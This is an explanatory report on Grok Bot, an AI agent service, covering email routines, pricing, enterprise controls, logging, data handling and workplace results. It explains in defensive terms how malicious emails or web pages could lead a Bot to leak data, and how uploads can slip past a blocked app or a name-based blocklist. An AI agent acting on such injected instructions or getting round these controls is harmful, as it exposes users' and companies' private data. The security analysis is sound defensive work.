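Bots can receive invoices, newsletters and reports at an address at mail.grokbot.com, without access to the user's own mailbox. New mail wakes a Bot only if the user has set up a routine to watch for it. The routine can watch for mail from anyone, from particular senders or from a whole domain, such as every address at a supplier's company.

Grok Bot scans incoming messages for spam and viruses, and those that fail can't start a routine. By default, the sender must also pass standard email authentication, according to SpaceXAI. Authentication helps show that a message came from the domain it names, so it would stop a crude forgery of a supplier's address but not mail from a hijacked account.

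Routines can't filter mail by subject line. Instead, the user can add a label to the address, as in yourname+receipts@mail.grokbot.com, and have a routine watch only mail sent there. Anyone who learns the labelled address can write to it, so the routine still needs a list of permitted senders.

Outgoing mail follows a stricter rule. An email the user asks for in chat goes out once Auto Review allows it, but one written by a routine stays a draft until the user presses "Send", and no setting changes this. The restriction makes sense because a stranger's message can start a routine. If the routine could also send mail, a malicious message might get the Bot to reply with private information while the user slept. The draft rule prevents this even when neither the Bot's model nor Auto Review catches the malicious message.

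SpaceXAI states this rule only for the Bots' own address. When a routine uses a connected Gmail account, Auto Review decides whether to ask first, so a message could go out without approval. It is safer to add an Ask first rule for sending email when connecting Gmail.

### An overnight sales routine

xAI's *Use cases*, from August, contains a sales task that suits a routine. The Bot researches 25 companies, finds up to three people to contact at each and drafts an email and a LinkedIn message for them. It then returns a list for review without sending anything. Once the results are reliable, xAI suggests running the research every night.

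At full size, the task could produce messages for 75 people, or 150 drafts before breakfast. Nobody will read those carefully, so five companies a night is more sensible. The Bot also needs a record of the companies it has covered, or it may research the same ones again the next night. Letz uses such a file for a weekly summary of news about a customer, and it would work equally well here. With those changes, a run might go like this:

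1. At 2 a.m. on a weekday, the schedule starts the routine and the cloud computer wakes.
2. The Bot opens the customer database and picks the five best prospects that aren't in its file. It leaves out any company already in an active "sequence", a planned series of sales messages.
3. It reads each company's website and data on which companies seem to be shopping for this kind of product. Letz's prospecting Bot also goes through webinars, podcasts, blog posts and posts on LinkedIn and X.
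4. It chooses up to three contacts per company and writes to each in the user's style, which it has learned from their sent mail. The emails go into Gmail as drafts, and the LinkedIn messages go into the review list.
5. It adds the five companies to its file, posts the list in the chat with a source for every claim, and stops.

In the morning, the user has at most 15 emails and 15 LinkedIn messages to edit, send or delete. The list should include the Bot's reason for choosing each person, because a well-written email to the wrong person is easy to approve by mistake.

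The routine may never start. In *Bot routines refuse to fire*, a post on Cursor's forum, KishoreKV described resetting the cloud computer several times before learning the cause from Cursor's staff. KishoreKV had access to Grok Bot through a linked subscription, but routines also depended on the user's Cursor plan, and KishoreKV's didn't include them. A run can also fail because all Grok Bot routines share an hourly limit, a known fault in mid-November. Grok Bot doesn't retry such a run, so the user would have to restart it in the morning.

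If the Bot has lost access to the customer database, it can't tell which companies already have a salesperson writing to them, so it should stop and report the problem. Losing the LinkedIn login is less serious, because the Bot can still research the companies elsewhere and mark the LinkedIn part as missing. The Bot may be able to log back in with a saved password, but if a site requires approval on the user's phone, the Bot will have to wait for the user before using that site.

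A changed website can do more harm than a lost login because the failure is harder to notice. If LinkedIn moves a person's recent posts to another part of the page, the Bot may report that there are none. The skill should therefore include instructions to distinguish "found nothing" from "couldn't look" and not to fill gaps with last week's data.

An overnight run can also stall if it needs approval, because the approval card will probably expire before the user wakes. This is a good reason to limit the night's work to reading and drafting, which should rarely need approval, and to leave sending for the morning. Every example in xAI's *Use Cases*, updated on 6 November, likewise stops for the user's review.

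### What to monitor and when to pause

The app keeps the 20 most recent runs of each routine. That covers four working weeks for the sales routine, but less than two hours for a routine that runs every five minutes, the shortest interval Grok Bot allows. The history shows whether each run succeeded or failed, with a reason for any failure. A successful run can still contain bad research, so the user needs to open a few sources each week and check them against the drafts. If the user keeps making the same correction, they should add it to the skill.

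Notifications help with runs that stop halfway. Cursor lets users turn them on for each Bot, so that they hear when it finishes or needs an answer. A missing report matters as well, since a routine that never started has nothing to announce. If an active routine hasn't run for 24 hours or more and shows no error, SpaceXAI asks users to report a bug. (Someone whose routine runs once a week should obviously wait longer.)

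SpaceXAI advises pausing a routine when the system it reads from or the expected way of working changes. For the sales routine, that could mean a new customer database, a redesigned website or a different rule about whom the team may contact. The user should then update the skill and try it on one company before resuming. Pausing also makes sense when drafts are piling up unread.

If the user is away for a long time, Grok Bot may ask whether to keep routines running and pause them if nobody answers, so it is worth checking them after a holiday. According to Cursor, hiding a Bot from the sidebar does not pause its routines.

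## Plans, usage limits and the falling cost of entry

A routine that runs every night uses some of its owner's allowance each time. The size of the allowance depends on the plan, and SpaceXAI changed the list of eligible plans at least three times in the product's first two months.

Grok Bot has no subscription of its own. At launch it was included in three plans: SuperGrok Heavy (the top plan for the Grok chatbot) at $300 a month, Cursor Ultra at $200, and Cursor Teams Premium at $120 a seat. KNTS's *Grok Bot brings always-on AI agents to your Mac and iPhone* lists all three prices, and the two Cursor prices match the launch-day record in Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Website* (2026). Because the $120 plan was for teams, someone buying an individual plan had to pay at least $200.

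| Date (2026) | Plans with Grok Bot | Cheapest way in, per month |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August | SuperGrok Heavy ($300), Cursor Ultra ($200), Cursor Teams Premium ($120 a seat) | $120 a seat |
| 21 August | Also SuperGrok Plus, Cursor Pro+ and Cursor Teams Standard ($40 a seat) | Probably $40 a seat |
| 26 August | Also SuperGrok ($30) and Cursor Pro ($20) | $20 |
| 12 October | The X Subscription for new customers: Premium ($30), Super ($100), Ultra ($200) | $30 |

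The "probably" is there because *Grok Bot is now included with more plans* (2026), SpaceXAI's announcement of 21 August, gave no prices. The $40 price comes from a copy of Cursor's team pricing page that Tech Dev Notes (2026) saved in June. Tech Dev Notes recorded the $20 and $30 prices from SpaceXAI's website on 26 August.

The cost of entry fell in August because SpaceXAI added Grok Bot to cheaper plans. There is no sign that it cut the price of any existing plan. The blogger Willison reported in *Cursor* that Cursor Pro already cost $20 and Ultra $200 in mid-2025. Willison also noted that SuperGrok cost $30 and SuperGrok Heavy $300 that July. The two team seats cost the same in June 2026 as they did in August.

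One of the launch offers later got worse. Under the terms in Cursor's *Get access with SuperGrok Heavy*, SuperGrok Heavy subscribers who linked their Grok account also received Cursor Ultra, a $200 plan, for free. Cursor staff confirmed in a forum thread, *Free Cursor Ultra with Grok*, that Ultra would last as long as the Heavy subscription. But according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Help* (2026), Cursor rewrote its guide on 21 August so that subscribers who linked after that date got only an allowance for Grok Bot, though Heavy still cost $300.

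### The X Subscription

On 12 October, SpaceXAI began selling a single subscription for Grok, Grok Bot, Cursor and the paid features of X. *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026) lists five tiers. The Free tier and Plus, which costs $8 a month, don't include Grok Bot. Premium, Super and Ultra do, and companies can buy seats on those three at the same prices. Premium costs $300 if paid a year in advance, which works out to $25 a month.

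SpaceXAI compares the $30 price of Premium with the "$90/month combined" that SuperGrok, Cursor Pro and X Premium+ used to cost. The sum is right. SuperGrok was $30, Cursor Pro was $20, and X had charged $40 for Premium+ since February 2025, according to TheWrap's *X Increases Subscription Price 82% After Grok 3 Launch*. But few people who wanted an office agent would have bought all three. They could get Grok Bot with Cursor Pro alone for $20, so the minimum price for them rose by half. For teams, the cheapest seat fell from $40 to $30.

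Existing subscribers can keep their old plan at its old price, or switch and get a partial refund for the time left on it. Cursor now calls the old plans "legacy" plans.

The tiers differ mainly in how much usage they include. Premium has four times the usage of Plus, Super 15 times and Ultra 50 times. Ultra gives nearly twice as much usage per dollar as Premium. Cursor's *Models & Pricing* lists the Plus allowance, on which all the multiples depend, only as "Base", so a buyer can't tell from them whether Premium, for example, is enough for a nightly report.

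### A separate allowance or a shared pool

On a legacy Cursor plan, Grok Bot has its own weekly allowance. Programming in Cursor draws on separate monthly allowances, so it doesn't reduce what is left for the Bots. On The X Subscription, one weekly pool covers the Bots, the coding agents in Cursor, and chat, voice, images and video in Grok. Unused allowance doesn't carry over on either kind of plan.

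The shared pool suits someone who never writes code, because the Bots can use nearly all of it. It is riskier for a programmer, since a few days of heavy coding could empty the pool before a Bot starts on Friday's report. SpaceXAI promises at least twice as much coding usage as on the comparable Cursor plan, but customers can't tell from that how much will be left for the Bots.

The two kinds of plan also handle extra usage differently. On The X Subscription, the user buys credit in advance and can have the service buy more automatically when the balance runs low. The credit expires after a year, according to Cursor's *Usage and limits*. On a legacy plan, a setting called "on-demand" lets the Bots keep working after the weekly allowance runs out, and Cursor bills the user for the extra usage.

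On-demand charges can surprise users. In the forum thread *Grok Bot gives no warning before weekly usage spills into paid On-Demand*, a user asked for a warning before paid usage begins and a breakdown of spending by product. Cursor's staff replied that the service was "working as intended" and passed both requests on. The on-demand budget also covers coding in Cursor, and the dashboard's meter doesn't show whether a charge came from a Bot or a coding agent.

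Legacy team plans have on-demand usage turned on by default. Because there is no warning, a routine could start costing a company money overnight without anyone having agreed to it. Staff suggest setting the on-demand limit to $0, which seems wise for anyone who hasn't yet seen how much their routines use.

### What uses up the allowance

How fast a user's allowance runs out depends mostly on how much work the agent does, and little on how many messages the user sends. Cursor's *Plans and billing* explains that the free trial measures work in agent steps and tokens. On paid plans, SpaceXAI bills extra usage by token cost, according to *Meet Grok Bot*. A step is one action and its result, and each step uses tokens for what the model reads, such as a web page, and what it writes.

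"What's on my calendar today?" might take one or two steps. "Research these 25 companies" is about as short a request, but it could take hundreds, because the Bot has to open and read several pages for each company. Retries after a page fails to load presumably count as steps too.

Some accounts can try Grok Bot with a fixed amount of usage credit that expires after seven days. One large job can use all of it, and Cursor doesn't replace spent credit, even if the result is disappointing. It makes sense to begin with a small job and check the usage screen before starting a bigger one.

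The trial never turns into a paid plan. A user who cancels it early loses the remaining credit and can't restart it. But a free trial started in the iPhone app through Apple's App Store becomes a paid subscription unless the user cancels it with Apple first.

### A user with both a Cursor and a SuperGrok plan

Suppose someone has kept two older subscriptions, Cursor Pro at $20 and SuperGrok at $30. They sign in to Grok Bot with their Cursor account and get the Pro allowance. They might expect to add the SuperGrok allowance by linking their Grok account, but the two don't add up. Grok Bot uses whichever subscription gives more, and these two are on the same tier:

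| Cursor plan | Equivalent plans for Grok Bot |
|---|---|
| Pro | SuperGrok, X Premium+ |
| Pro+ | SuperGrok Plus |
| Ultra | SuperGrok Heavy |

A user who pays $50 a month gets the same Bot allowance as someone who pays $20 for Cursor Pro. The other $30 pays for the Grok chatbot, which has its own weekly limit. If the Grok app shows a message that this limit has run out, the Bots aren't affected.

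Cursor describes a link as a "usage grant" on the user's one Cursor account, so linking doesn't create a second usage meter. Cursor doesn't explain why it won't add the allowances together. Presumably it doesn't want people to combine two cheap plans instead of buying a more expensive one.

If the user upgraded to SuperGrok Plus, linking would move their Bots up a tier. A link is permanent, so it is safer to check which Cursor account they are signed in to first. Cursor's *Link SuperGrok for Grok Bot* says that even the company's support staff cannot move a link to another account. SpaceXAI tells users who linked the wrong account to contact support with the details of both accounts, so a correction may be possible, but it would be unwise to count on one.

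Suppose the user stays on Pro and enables on-demand usage with a $20 monthly limit. Coding in Cursor has already used $18 of that when the Bots' weekly allowance runs out. A Bot then starts a job that will cost $6. The job reaches the limit after the first $2 but keeps running, so the month's bill for extra usage is $24.

Cursor lets a Bot finish what it is doing after reaching the limit. On-demand usage then stops until the user raises the limit or a new billing period begins. This is reasonable, since an unfinished job may be worthless, and a Bot that stopped midway through updating a customer database could leave a mess. SpaceXAI says a task can go "a little past" the limit but gives no maximum. If several Bots are working when usage reaches the limit, each could presumably finish its job. A user with a strict budget is safer setting the limit below what they can afford.

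The user could also switch to Premium. This would save $20 a month and add X's paid features, but the Bots would share a pool with Cursor and the Grok chatbot. The user would also lose Cursor Pro's allowance for other companies' models, so someone who codes with Claude every day could easily end up paying more.

### Why SpaceXSI sells everything together

Smith (2026), in *One Bill for Grok, Cursor, and X*, interprets the bundle as an attempt to become the "single line item" for a customer's coding tool, chatbot and social media account. This should help SpaceXAI find users for Grok Bot. A programmer who subscribes for Cursor already has access to the Bots and can try one without asking a manager for more money. The bundle also makes leaving harder, because a customer who is unhappy with the Bots can't cancel them without losing paid access to Cursor and the checkmark on X.

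The bundle also favours SpaceXAI's own models. In Cursor, the shared pool covers only Grok models and Cursor's Composer. A programmer who chooses Claude or GPT there pays the full list price from the first request, out of prepaid credit. Many programmers who used to choose Claude will probably try Grok now that it costs them nothing extra, and I suspect this matters to SpaceXAI at least as much as the subscription fees.

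Grok Bot is an exception because a Bot may use Claude Opus 5.5 without its user buying credit, though the user can't ask for that model.

The single bill also makes it difficult to tell what Grok Bot itself costs. Nobody outside the company can say how much of the $30 for Premium pays for the Bots. Its share of the shared pool is also unclear, because SpaceXAI's *Pricing* states that usage costs "vary by product" but gives no rate for Grok Bot. Even with a published rate, a customer couldn't work out the price of a new job in advance, since nobody knows how many pages the Bot will have to read or how often it will have to try again.

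The best way to estimate how much of the allowance a recurring job will use is to check the usage meter, run the job once while nothing else is using the account, and check the meter again. If researching five companies uses 4% of the weekly allowance, doing it every weeknight will use about 20%. Two or three test runs give a better estimate than one, because some companies have much more to read about than others.

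The estimate will also go out of date. SpaceXAI says that version 1.0 of Grok Bot needs fewer resources to complete a task, so a job measured in October may have become cheaper in November. A website redesign could make it more expensive again. SpaceXAI's account of its support operation (2026) puts the cost of its cheapest tickets at $0.20 to $0.30, but the company reached that figure only after adjusting the work to use fewer resources. New customers can expect to pay more at first, so it makes sense to leave some of the weekly allowance free until the routine has run for a few weeks.

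## What companies can control, and what they cannot

SpaceXAI opened Grok Bot to enterprises on 3 September and added controls over who could use it, what it could reach on the internet and what an administrator could audit. Grok and Cursor Enterprise customers got two weeks of free use and could invite their whole organisation, including people without a paid seat. Large companies negotiate their own price.

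SpaceXAI has not published a price for Grok Bot after the free weeks. It sells Enterprise as a custom plan with volume discounts, and Cursor refers its Enterprise customers to their account executive. The closest public guide is the $30 to $200 a month that smaller companies pay for a seat. Administrators can see how much of their spending goes to Grok Bot, but they can't cap it separately. A company that invited everyone during the free weeks had good reason to agree on a price before they ended.

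### What smaller teams go without

Smaller companies can buy Cursor's Teams plan online without talking to a salesperson. The plan includes Grok Bot but few of the controls, which wasn't clear at first. On 2 September, Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise* described an off switch and a network policy without limiting either to the Enterprise plan. The next day, Cursor added a security page with a set of Enterprise-only controls, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026). By 12 November, the division looked like this:

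| What an administrator can do | Default | On self-serve Teams? |
|---|---|---|
| Turn Grok Bot on or off for everyone | Off on Enterprise | No, it is always on |
| Limit where the cloud computers connect | No limit | No |
| Stop employees from switching off Auto Review | They can switch it off | No |
| Screen what goes to the AI models | Not set up | No |
| Record what Bots do | Off | No |
| Stop Bots from running commands as root | Root allowed | No |
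| Delete old data automatically | Off | No |
| Block a connected app | Follows the company's Cursor policy | Yes |
| Limit commands on employees' own computers | Each employee chooses | Yes |
| Let Bots have an email address | Off | Yes |

Teams customers also lack audit logs and SCIM, a standard that lets a company's staff directory add and remove accounts automatically.

Companies have no switch to turn Grok Bot off, and this is the hardest gap to defend. A firm that bought Cursor for its programmers has also given every member of the team an agent that can sign in to email and accounting software. The only exceptions are teams on an old privacy setting or an old billing plan, where Grok Bot stays off. The firm can block particular apps and forbid commands on laptops. It can also write Team Rules, standing instructions for every member's Bots, such as "never move company data to personal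 accounts". But these rules only guide the model, which may not follow them.

Enterprise administrators can make exceptions for groups of employees, but most exceptions can only loosen the company's settings. If the finance department needs stricter limits than marketing on what Bots can do to laptops, the administrator has to set the strict limit for everyone and then relax it for marketing. An employee who belongs to several groups gets the most permissive setting. For network policy, however, a group's policy can be tighter than the company's, and the most restrictive one applies.

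### Where a Bot can connect

Unless an administrator sets a network policy, the cloud computers can reach any address on the internet. The strictest policy is an allowlist, which permits connections only to destinations the company lists and those the computer needs to run. A looser version adds Cursor's own default destinations. If a malicious web page causes a Bot to send files to an attacker's site, an allowlist should block the transfer.

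An allowlist doesn't cover connected apps by default, because their traffic doesn't pass through the cloud computer. To cover them, an administrator has to turn on "Apply to MCP servers". Each app then works only if the addresses it connects to are on the list. The Google Drive app, for example, needs `www.googleapis.com` and `sheets.googleapis.com`, so listing the address people type into a browser isn't enough.

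Even a complete allowlist restricts only which sites data can go to, not whose account receives it. If a company allows a storage site for its own files, a Bot could upload those files to someone's private account on the same site.

Between 2 and 12 November, SpaceXAI added a simpler option that blocks up to 50 listed sites and allows all others. The list covers connected apps without the extra switch, but SpaceXAI calls it "best effort, not a security boundary". It matches names such as `example.com`, so requests to a site's numeric IP address get through, as do some encrypted connections. The list should keep a Bot from opening a blocked site by mistake, but it is a poor defence against an attacker who chooses the Bot's commands.

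The list also has side effects. Once it contains even one site, the tool Bots use to read web pages stops running scripts on any page, so some permitted pages come back empty. When a Bot's browser reaches a blocked site, it usually shows a connection error rather than a notice that the company has blocked the site, so employees may report this as a fault.

### Blocking a file-sharing service

An administrator who wants to keep company documents off a file-sharing service that many employees use privately can block the service's connected app. The app then appears in Grok Bot as "Disabled by team admin".

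An employee now asks a Bot to put a sales report in their private folder there. The Bot can't use the app, so it opens the service's website. If the employee has saved the login in Vault, the Bot can sign in and upload the report. Auto Review may not stop the upload, since the employee asked for it.

SpaceXAI confirms in its security FAQ that blocking an app leaves its website accessible. An Enterprise administrator can block the website by adding it to the blocked list, and the change reaches running computers within about a minute. The entry covers the site's subdomains, but the administrator must separately block any other domain the service uses to receive uploads. An allowlist that omits the service would be more reliable.

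The network policy covers the cloud computers, so a Bot with permission to run commands on the employee's laptop could presumably still upload the report from there. The administrator can prevent this by setting local execution to "Never allow". The employee can still upload the report by hand, and preventing that is a job for the company's ordinary security tools.

On the Teams plan, the administrator can block the app and local commands but not the website. The best remaining option is a Team Rule that forbids uploads to the service, but a Bot may ignore it.

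### Controls on actions and on what the models read

Employees can switch Auto Review off unless an Enterprise administrator enforces it. The company's own review rules also stop applying if the administrator turns enforcement off.

In early September, Cursor let administrators write "block" instructions for actions that were never acceptable. The November rules offer only "Ask first" and "Allow automatically". Under an Ask first rule for payments, Grok Bot shows a card to the employee it works for, who can approve the payment. Auto Review may still refuse an action on its own judgement, but administrators can no longer write a rule that forbids one outright. That seems a real loss, given how readily people approve such requests.

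Inference hooks let a company check each request before Grok Bot sends it to an AI model. Cursor first sends the request to a security server that the company runs or rents, and that server allows or refuses it. The request includes the material a Bot has gathered, such as web pages and results from apps. A company could use the hooks to keep customers' medical details from outside model providers, or to catch a prompt injection before it reaches the model.

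The hooks don't check actions. A Bot could copy a confidential file to a website using a command that names the file, without sending the contents to the model, so the hook could check only the file's name. The hooks also start in "Shadow mode", which records what they would have refused but blocks nothing, so that administrators can find false alarms first. They don't protect a company until it turns this mode off. The hooks were still in beta on 23 November.

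### What the logs record

Enterprise customers have two kinds of log. The audit log covers administration: who created a Bot, who gained access, who connected an app and who changed a routine. It doesn't show what the Bots did. Action Recording does, but it is off by default, so a company that turns it on after an incident will probably have no record of the incident.

When it is on, Cursor keeps the records for 90 days. They show which tools a Bot used, how each use ended, and whether Auto Review, a hook or the employee allowed it. They also include calls to connected apps, so they should in principle reveal background check-ins like those NewCore's researcher found.

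According to SpaceXAI, the records leave out most of the content. They contain web addresses without the part after the question mark, and terminal commands with secrets removed. For computer use, they include the number of actions and screenshots, but not the screenshots themselves, the clicks or the typed text. Someone investigating a leak could learn that a Bot transferred a file at 3 p.m. and that Auto Review allowed it, but not which file.

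This is a sensible compromise for privacy, since a full recording would contain employees' messages and customers' data. It works less well for a company that has to explain to a regulator what it lost. In late October, SpaceXAI also described an optional export of users' prompts, Bots' replies and the data that passed through connected apps, but the November documentation no longer mentions it. Companies can still send the action records to their own logging system and keep them there for longer than 90 days.

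If the logs show a Bot doing damage, an administrator can terminate the employee's cloud computer, which stops all the Bots on it. But the employee's next session starts a fresh computer with the old disk. To lock the employee out, the administrator also has to remove their access to Grok Bot and end their sessions in the company's sign-in system.

### What no plan offers

Some limits apply even to Enterprise customers. Grok Bot runs only on computers that Cursor hosts, so a bank that requires such systems to run in its own data centre can't use it. Companies can't replace Cursor's system image with their own. They can install their own security software on every cloud computer, but Cursor provides no ready-made security feed.

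The lack of dedicated IP addresses matters most to companies that protect internal systems by admitting only known addresses. Enterprise customers can avoid the problem by installing a networking program that connects the cloud computers to their private network.

Some companies also decrypt and inspect their employees' internet traffic. SpaceXAI tells them to exempt Cursor's domains, because inspection breaks the link to the cloud computer. Companies that make this exemption can't use their inspection tools to read the traffic between an employee's Grok Bot app and Cursor.

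Each employee has one computer for all the teams they belong to. A consultant on two clients' teams would have both clients' files and logins on that computer, so companies that share contractors should probably insist on a separate Cursor user for each client.

### Retention, training and location

Cursor changed several of its answers on data between September and November. The comparison below starts with its documentation of 2 September.

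| Subject | Early September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic deletion of old data | Not available | Three settings, all off by default |
| Processing only in the US | Customers had to ask about a commitment | Available to customers who enrol |
| Screening data before it reaches a model | Not available | Inference hooks, in beta |
| Company's list of permitted AI models | Followed by default, without a guarantee | Doesn't apply to Grok Bot |
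| Record of which model handled a request | In the usage analytics | Not shown |
| Changes to the network policy | Took effect after a restart | Reach running computers in about a minute |
| Security certificates | ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 | The same |

Most of the changes favour customers, but the ones about models don't. On 25 October, SpaceXAI still said that Grok Bot followed a company's list of permitted models by default and that the analytics named the model behind each request. By 2 November, it had replaced this with a plain statement that the list doesn't apply to Grok Bot. A company whose contracts limit which firms may handle its data has therefore lost a partial safeguard, and SpaceXAI's only advice is to contact the account team.

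The new retention settings can delete messages, cloud computers or whole Bots after a period the company chooses. That period can be from 30 days to a year for messages and computers, and from 60 days to a year for Bots. For a Bot, it is counted from the last time anyone messaged it. A Bot that sends a good report every Monday might never need a message, so Grok Bot could delete it along with its routine. The owner gets an email 30 days before the deletion and can save the Bot by messaging it. Grok Bot doesn't warn anyone before it deletes old messages, and deleted data can't be recovered.

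Companies that leave these settings off rely on their contract. Cursor's data processing agreement requires it to delete or return data within 30 days of a written instruction after the service ends.

When a team has Privacy Mode on, Cursor promises not to use the team's data to train models, and its servers assume that training is forbidden if they can't check the setting. This promise didn't change between September and November. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reported on a possible problem that Cursor's engineers had discovered in the weeks before the August launch, while developing Grok Bot. The investigation doesn't establish that SpaceX trained on anyone's data, but it suggests that companies should ask how Cursor's data is now separated from SpaceX's.

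Grok Bot's computers are in the United States. Customers can also keep model processing and stored data there by enrolling in Cursor's programme for US-only processing, which didn't cover Grok Bot by default until late October. Enterprise customers can't choose to keep Grok Bot's computers in Europe, although SpaceXAI's pricing page invites them to "control where your data lives". Grok Bot is therefore unsuitable for a European company that needs its data to stay in Europe.

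Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, holds two certificates from the auditor Schellman that cover Grok Bot. ISO 27001 concerns how an organisation manages information security, and ISO 42001 concerns how it governs the AI it builds and runs. The certificates are evidence that Anysphere has working procedures for both, but they don't certify that a Bot will resist an attack. Profero found its eight weaknesses in Grok Bot when the certificates already covered the product.

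### Grok Build and the question of trust

Many of these protections depend on the company doing what it says on servers that customers can't inspect, so its record with Grok Build, the separate coding agent, is relevant.

In July, a researcher publishing as cereblab intercepted the data that Grok Build sent from a test computer, and The Hacker News (2026) reported the results. The test repository held 12 gigabytes of files that the model never read. Grok Build exchanged about 192 kilobytes with the model, but it also sent 5.1 gigabytes, roughly 27,800 times as much, to a storage account run by SpaceXAI. Cereblab recovered the repository's full history from one intercepted upload, along with a file that the agent had been told not to open.

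Turning off "Improve the model" didn't stop the upload, because that setting controlled training. In the same researcher's tests, Claude Code and Codex sent no such copy of the repository. SpaceXAI had marketed Grok Build as not transmitting code, according to The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud*. The test proved that the company received and stored the files, but not that anyone read them or trained a model on them.

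SpaceXAI stopped the uploads on 13 July, a day after cereblab published, and Musk promised that all previously uploaded user data would be "completely and utterly deleted". Within days the company also released Grok Build's source code. Slashdot's *'Grok Build' Coding Tool Open Sourced This Week* reports that the company acknowledged keeping data by default, except for customers with a zero-retention agreement, which enterprises had automatically.

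The company also said that users had always been able to disable uploads and that it had respected their choice. This may be true of a privacy command in the program, but a developer who had turned off "Improve the model" could easily have believed that their code was not being uploaded.

The first fix was a setting on SpaceXAI's servers, which the company could have reversed without telling anyone, as CyberInsider's *SpaceXAI admits Grok retained developer data in open source announcement* noted. In the published code, Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, found remnants of the upload feature, but one of its main functions now returned an error. Outsiders can check that change, but not whether SpaceXAI deleted the data. Axios reported that it was also unclear how many users the uploads had affected, how long SpaceXAI had kept the data and whether anyone had looked at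 it.

None of this shows that Grok Bot, a different product that runs on Cursor's systems, collects more than it should. But cereblab could detect Grok Build's uploads because the program ran on a computer the researcher controlled. The files Grok Bot works on are already in Cursor's cloud, where a customer has no comparable way to see what happens to them. Companies have to rely more on contracts and audits, so it matters that SpaceXAI has never explained why Grok Build uploaded whole repositories.

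Grok Build was in the news again in November, this time over apps people had made with it and published online. The security firm Claroc tested 43,551 app addresses and found 37,571 still online, of which 94.7% opened without a login, according to 凤凰网's *Grok Build被曝数据暴露* (2026). Most were harmless apps such as games and calculators, but Claroc estimated that 650 to 800 contained private data. Employees of SpaceXAI and X had made 24 of the exposed apps, including a sales map with 594 customer accounts.

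*A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* (Dent, 2026) attributed the leak to a flaw in Grok Build. SpaceXSI replied that apps stay private until their creators share them, and that its employees' accounts default to "only me". But when Claroc published an app from a test account, "anyone with the link" was already selected. SpaceXSI's statement and Claroc's result can both be true if employees and customers had different defaults.

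Grok Bot's template links are also public by default on the Teams plan, but an administrator can restrict sharing to the team.

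## What Bots have been shown to achieve at work

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of how well Grok Bot does its work, such as a trial that compares Bots with people on the same jobs. The best independent evidence comes from two reviewers who each used it for about a week. SpaceXAI named three customers in September but gave no results for any of them, and nearly all the impressive figures come from its own offices.

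### How many people use it

Thousands of organisations had adopted Grok Bot by 3 September, according to SpaceXAI's enterprise announcement. The named customers are Legora, which makes AI software for lawyers, the server manufacturer Supermicro, and ServiceTitan, which sells software to plumbers and other trades. SpaceXAI didn't quote any of them or say which jobs they give to Bots. Grok Bot had launched 23 days earlier, and large companies had been on a waiting list until that day. An "organisation" could therefore be a small team, or a big firm where one programmer with a Cursor seat had tried a Bot.

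SpaceXAI also said that users had created "millions" of Bots. The word is in square brackets in the original, like a placeholder awaiting confirmation. The number is possible but high. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told analysts that Grok Bot had 800,000 paid weekly users in early October, twice as many as in September. That makes about 400,000 in September, so even two million Bots would mean five for every paid weekly user. Some of the Bots presumably belonged to people who had tried the product and left. Creating a Bot takes minutes, so the total is poor evidence of work done.

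Weekly use is better evidence, since people tend to stop using a tool that doesn't help them. But the number of users doubled soon after SpaceXAI added Grok Bot to its $20 and $30 plans, so some of the growth probably came from the lower entry price.

SpaceXAI says the heaviest use is outside engineering. It gave no breakdown, but the claim is plausible, because Cursor's programmers already had coding agents.

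### Sales drafts and customer records

SpaceXAI's sales examples include the overnight research and drafting described earlier, with the salesperson approving every message before it goes out. Forkast adds that the company's own sales Bot scores possible contacts using data on who seems ready to buy.

This can save hours of reading, but more drafts are useful only if they bring more replies. A sales team could check whether they do by comparing reply rates for Bot-drafted and human-written messages to similar companies. SpaceXAI's enterprise announcement does not include such a comparison.

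SpaceXAI's sales staff now share a Bot that updates customer records in Salesforce from call transcripts, according to Wang and colleagues. In doing so, it changes information that other staff rely on. Another Bot edits the slides during a call so that the agreed next steps appear before the meeting ends.

Roman, who works on the product, considers it a great advantage that the work "lands where a human would put it", but mistakes end up there too. *Early Impressions of Grok Bot*, a review from the digital agency Mostly Serious, describes three errors within ten minutes. Grok Bot changed someone's gender, wrongly identified a client contact as the leader of a project they were barely involved in, and reported that the agency was a finalist for work it had heard nothing about. The last two errors involve information that a sales database would hold. If a Bot recorded the false "finalist" status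 there, a manager might count on revenue that was unlikely to arrive. Salespeople should therefore check the Bot's notes soon after a call, while they still remember what the customer said.

SpaceXAI's recruiting example raises a similar problem. In it, a Bot builds a shortlist overnight, texts candidates good luck before their interviews and afterwards submits scorecards based on recorded calls. A scorecard is supposed to contain the interviewer's judgement. If the interviewer doesn't read it before the Bot submits it, the company may reject someone because of a language model's assessment.

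### Receipts, invoices and vendor spending

SpaceXAI's staff also use Bots to pull expense receipts out of email. This task suits a Bot well because the employee can check the receipts against a card statement to see whether any are missing.

Invoices need more care because the company is about to pay them. In a demonstration on its product page in late November, SpaceXAI shows one Bot passing three new invoices to another, which compares them with the purchase orders, the records of what the company agreed to buy. Two match, and the Bot refers the third to an employee, which is a sensible division of labour.

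*Building an accounting team with Grok Bot* (Bains, Smerdon and Jenks, 2026) describes five Team Bots in SpaceXAI's own accounting department, each with a place on the organisation chart under a human manager. One checks contracts and opens or closes customer accounts, and another verifies contract details and produces invoices. The others answer billing questions, match incoming payments to invoices and pursue unpaid bills. The department says it can handle more work "without increasing headcount at the same rate", which suggests it is still hiring.

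SpaceXAI gives a dollar figure for one finance example, a procurement Bot. The Bot monitors a company's vendor spending, its use of what it pays for and its contract renewal dates, then looks for costs to cut or terms to renegotiate. SpaceXAI says the Bot has "surfaced" tens of thousands of dollars in savings across software subscriptions, recurring purchases and vendor services.

"Surfaced" means the Bot pointed out the savings. The company keeps the money only if someone cancels the subscription or negotiates the lower price. SpaceXAI didn't say whose money it was or what their total budget was. The total matters because a saving of $50,000 is 10% of a $500,000 budget but only 0.5% of a $10 million one. A finance manager with a spreadsheet might have found the same unused subscriptions.

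Still, this is a good use of a Bot, because people forget renewal dates and a manager can check a suggestion before acting on it. But the manager should ask around before cancelling anything, because software that looks unused in October may be essential for the annual accounts.

### The customer-support case

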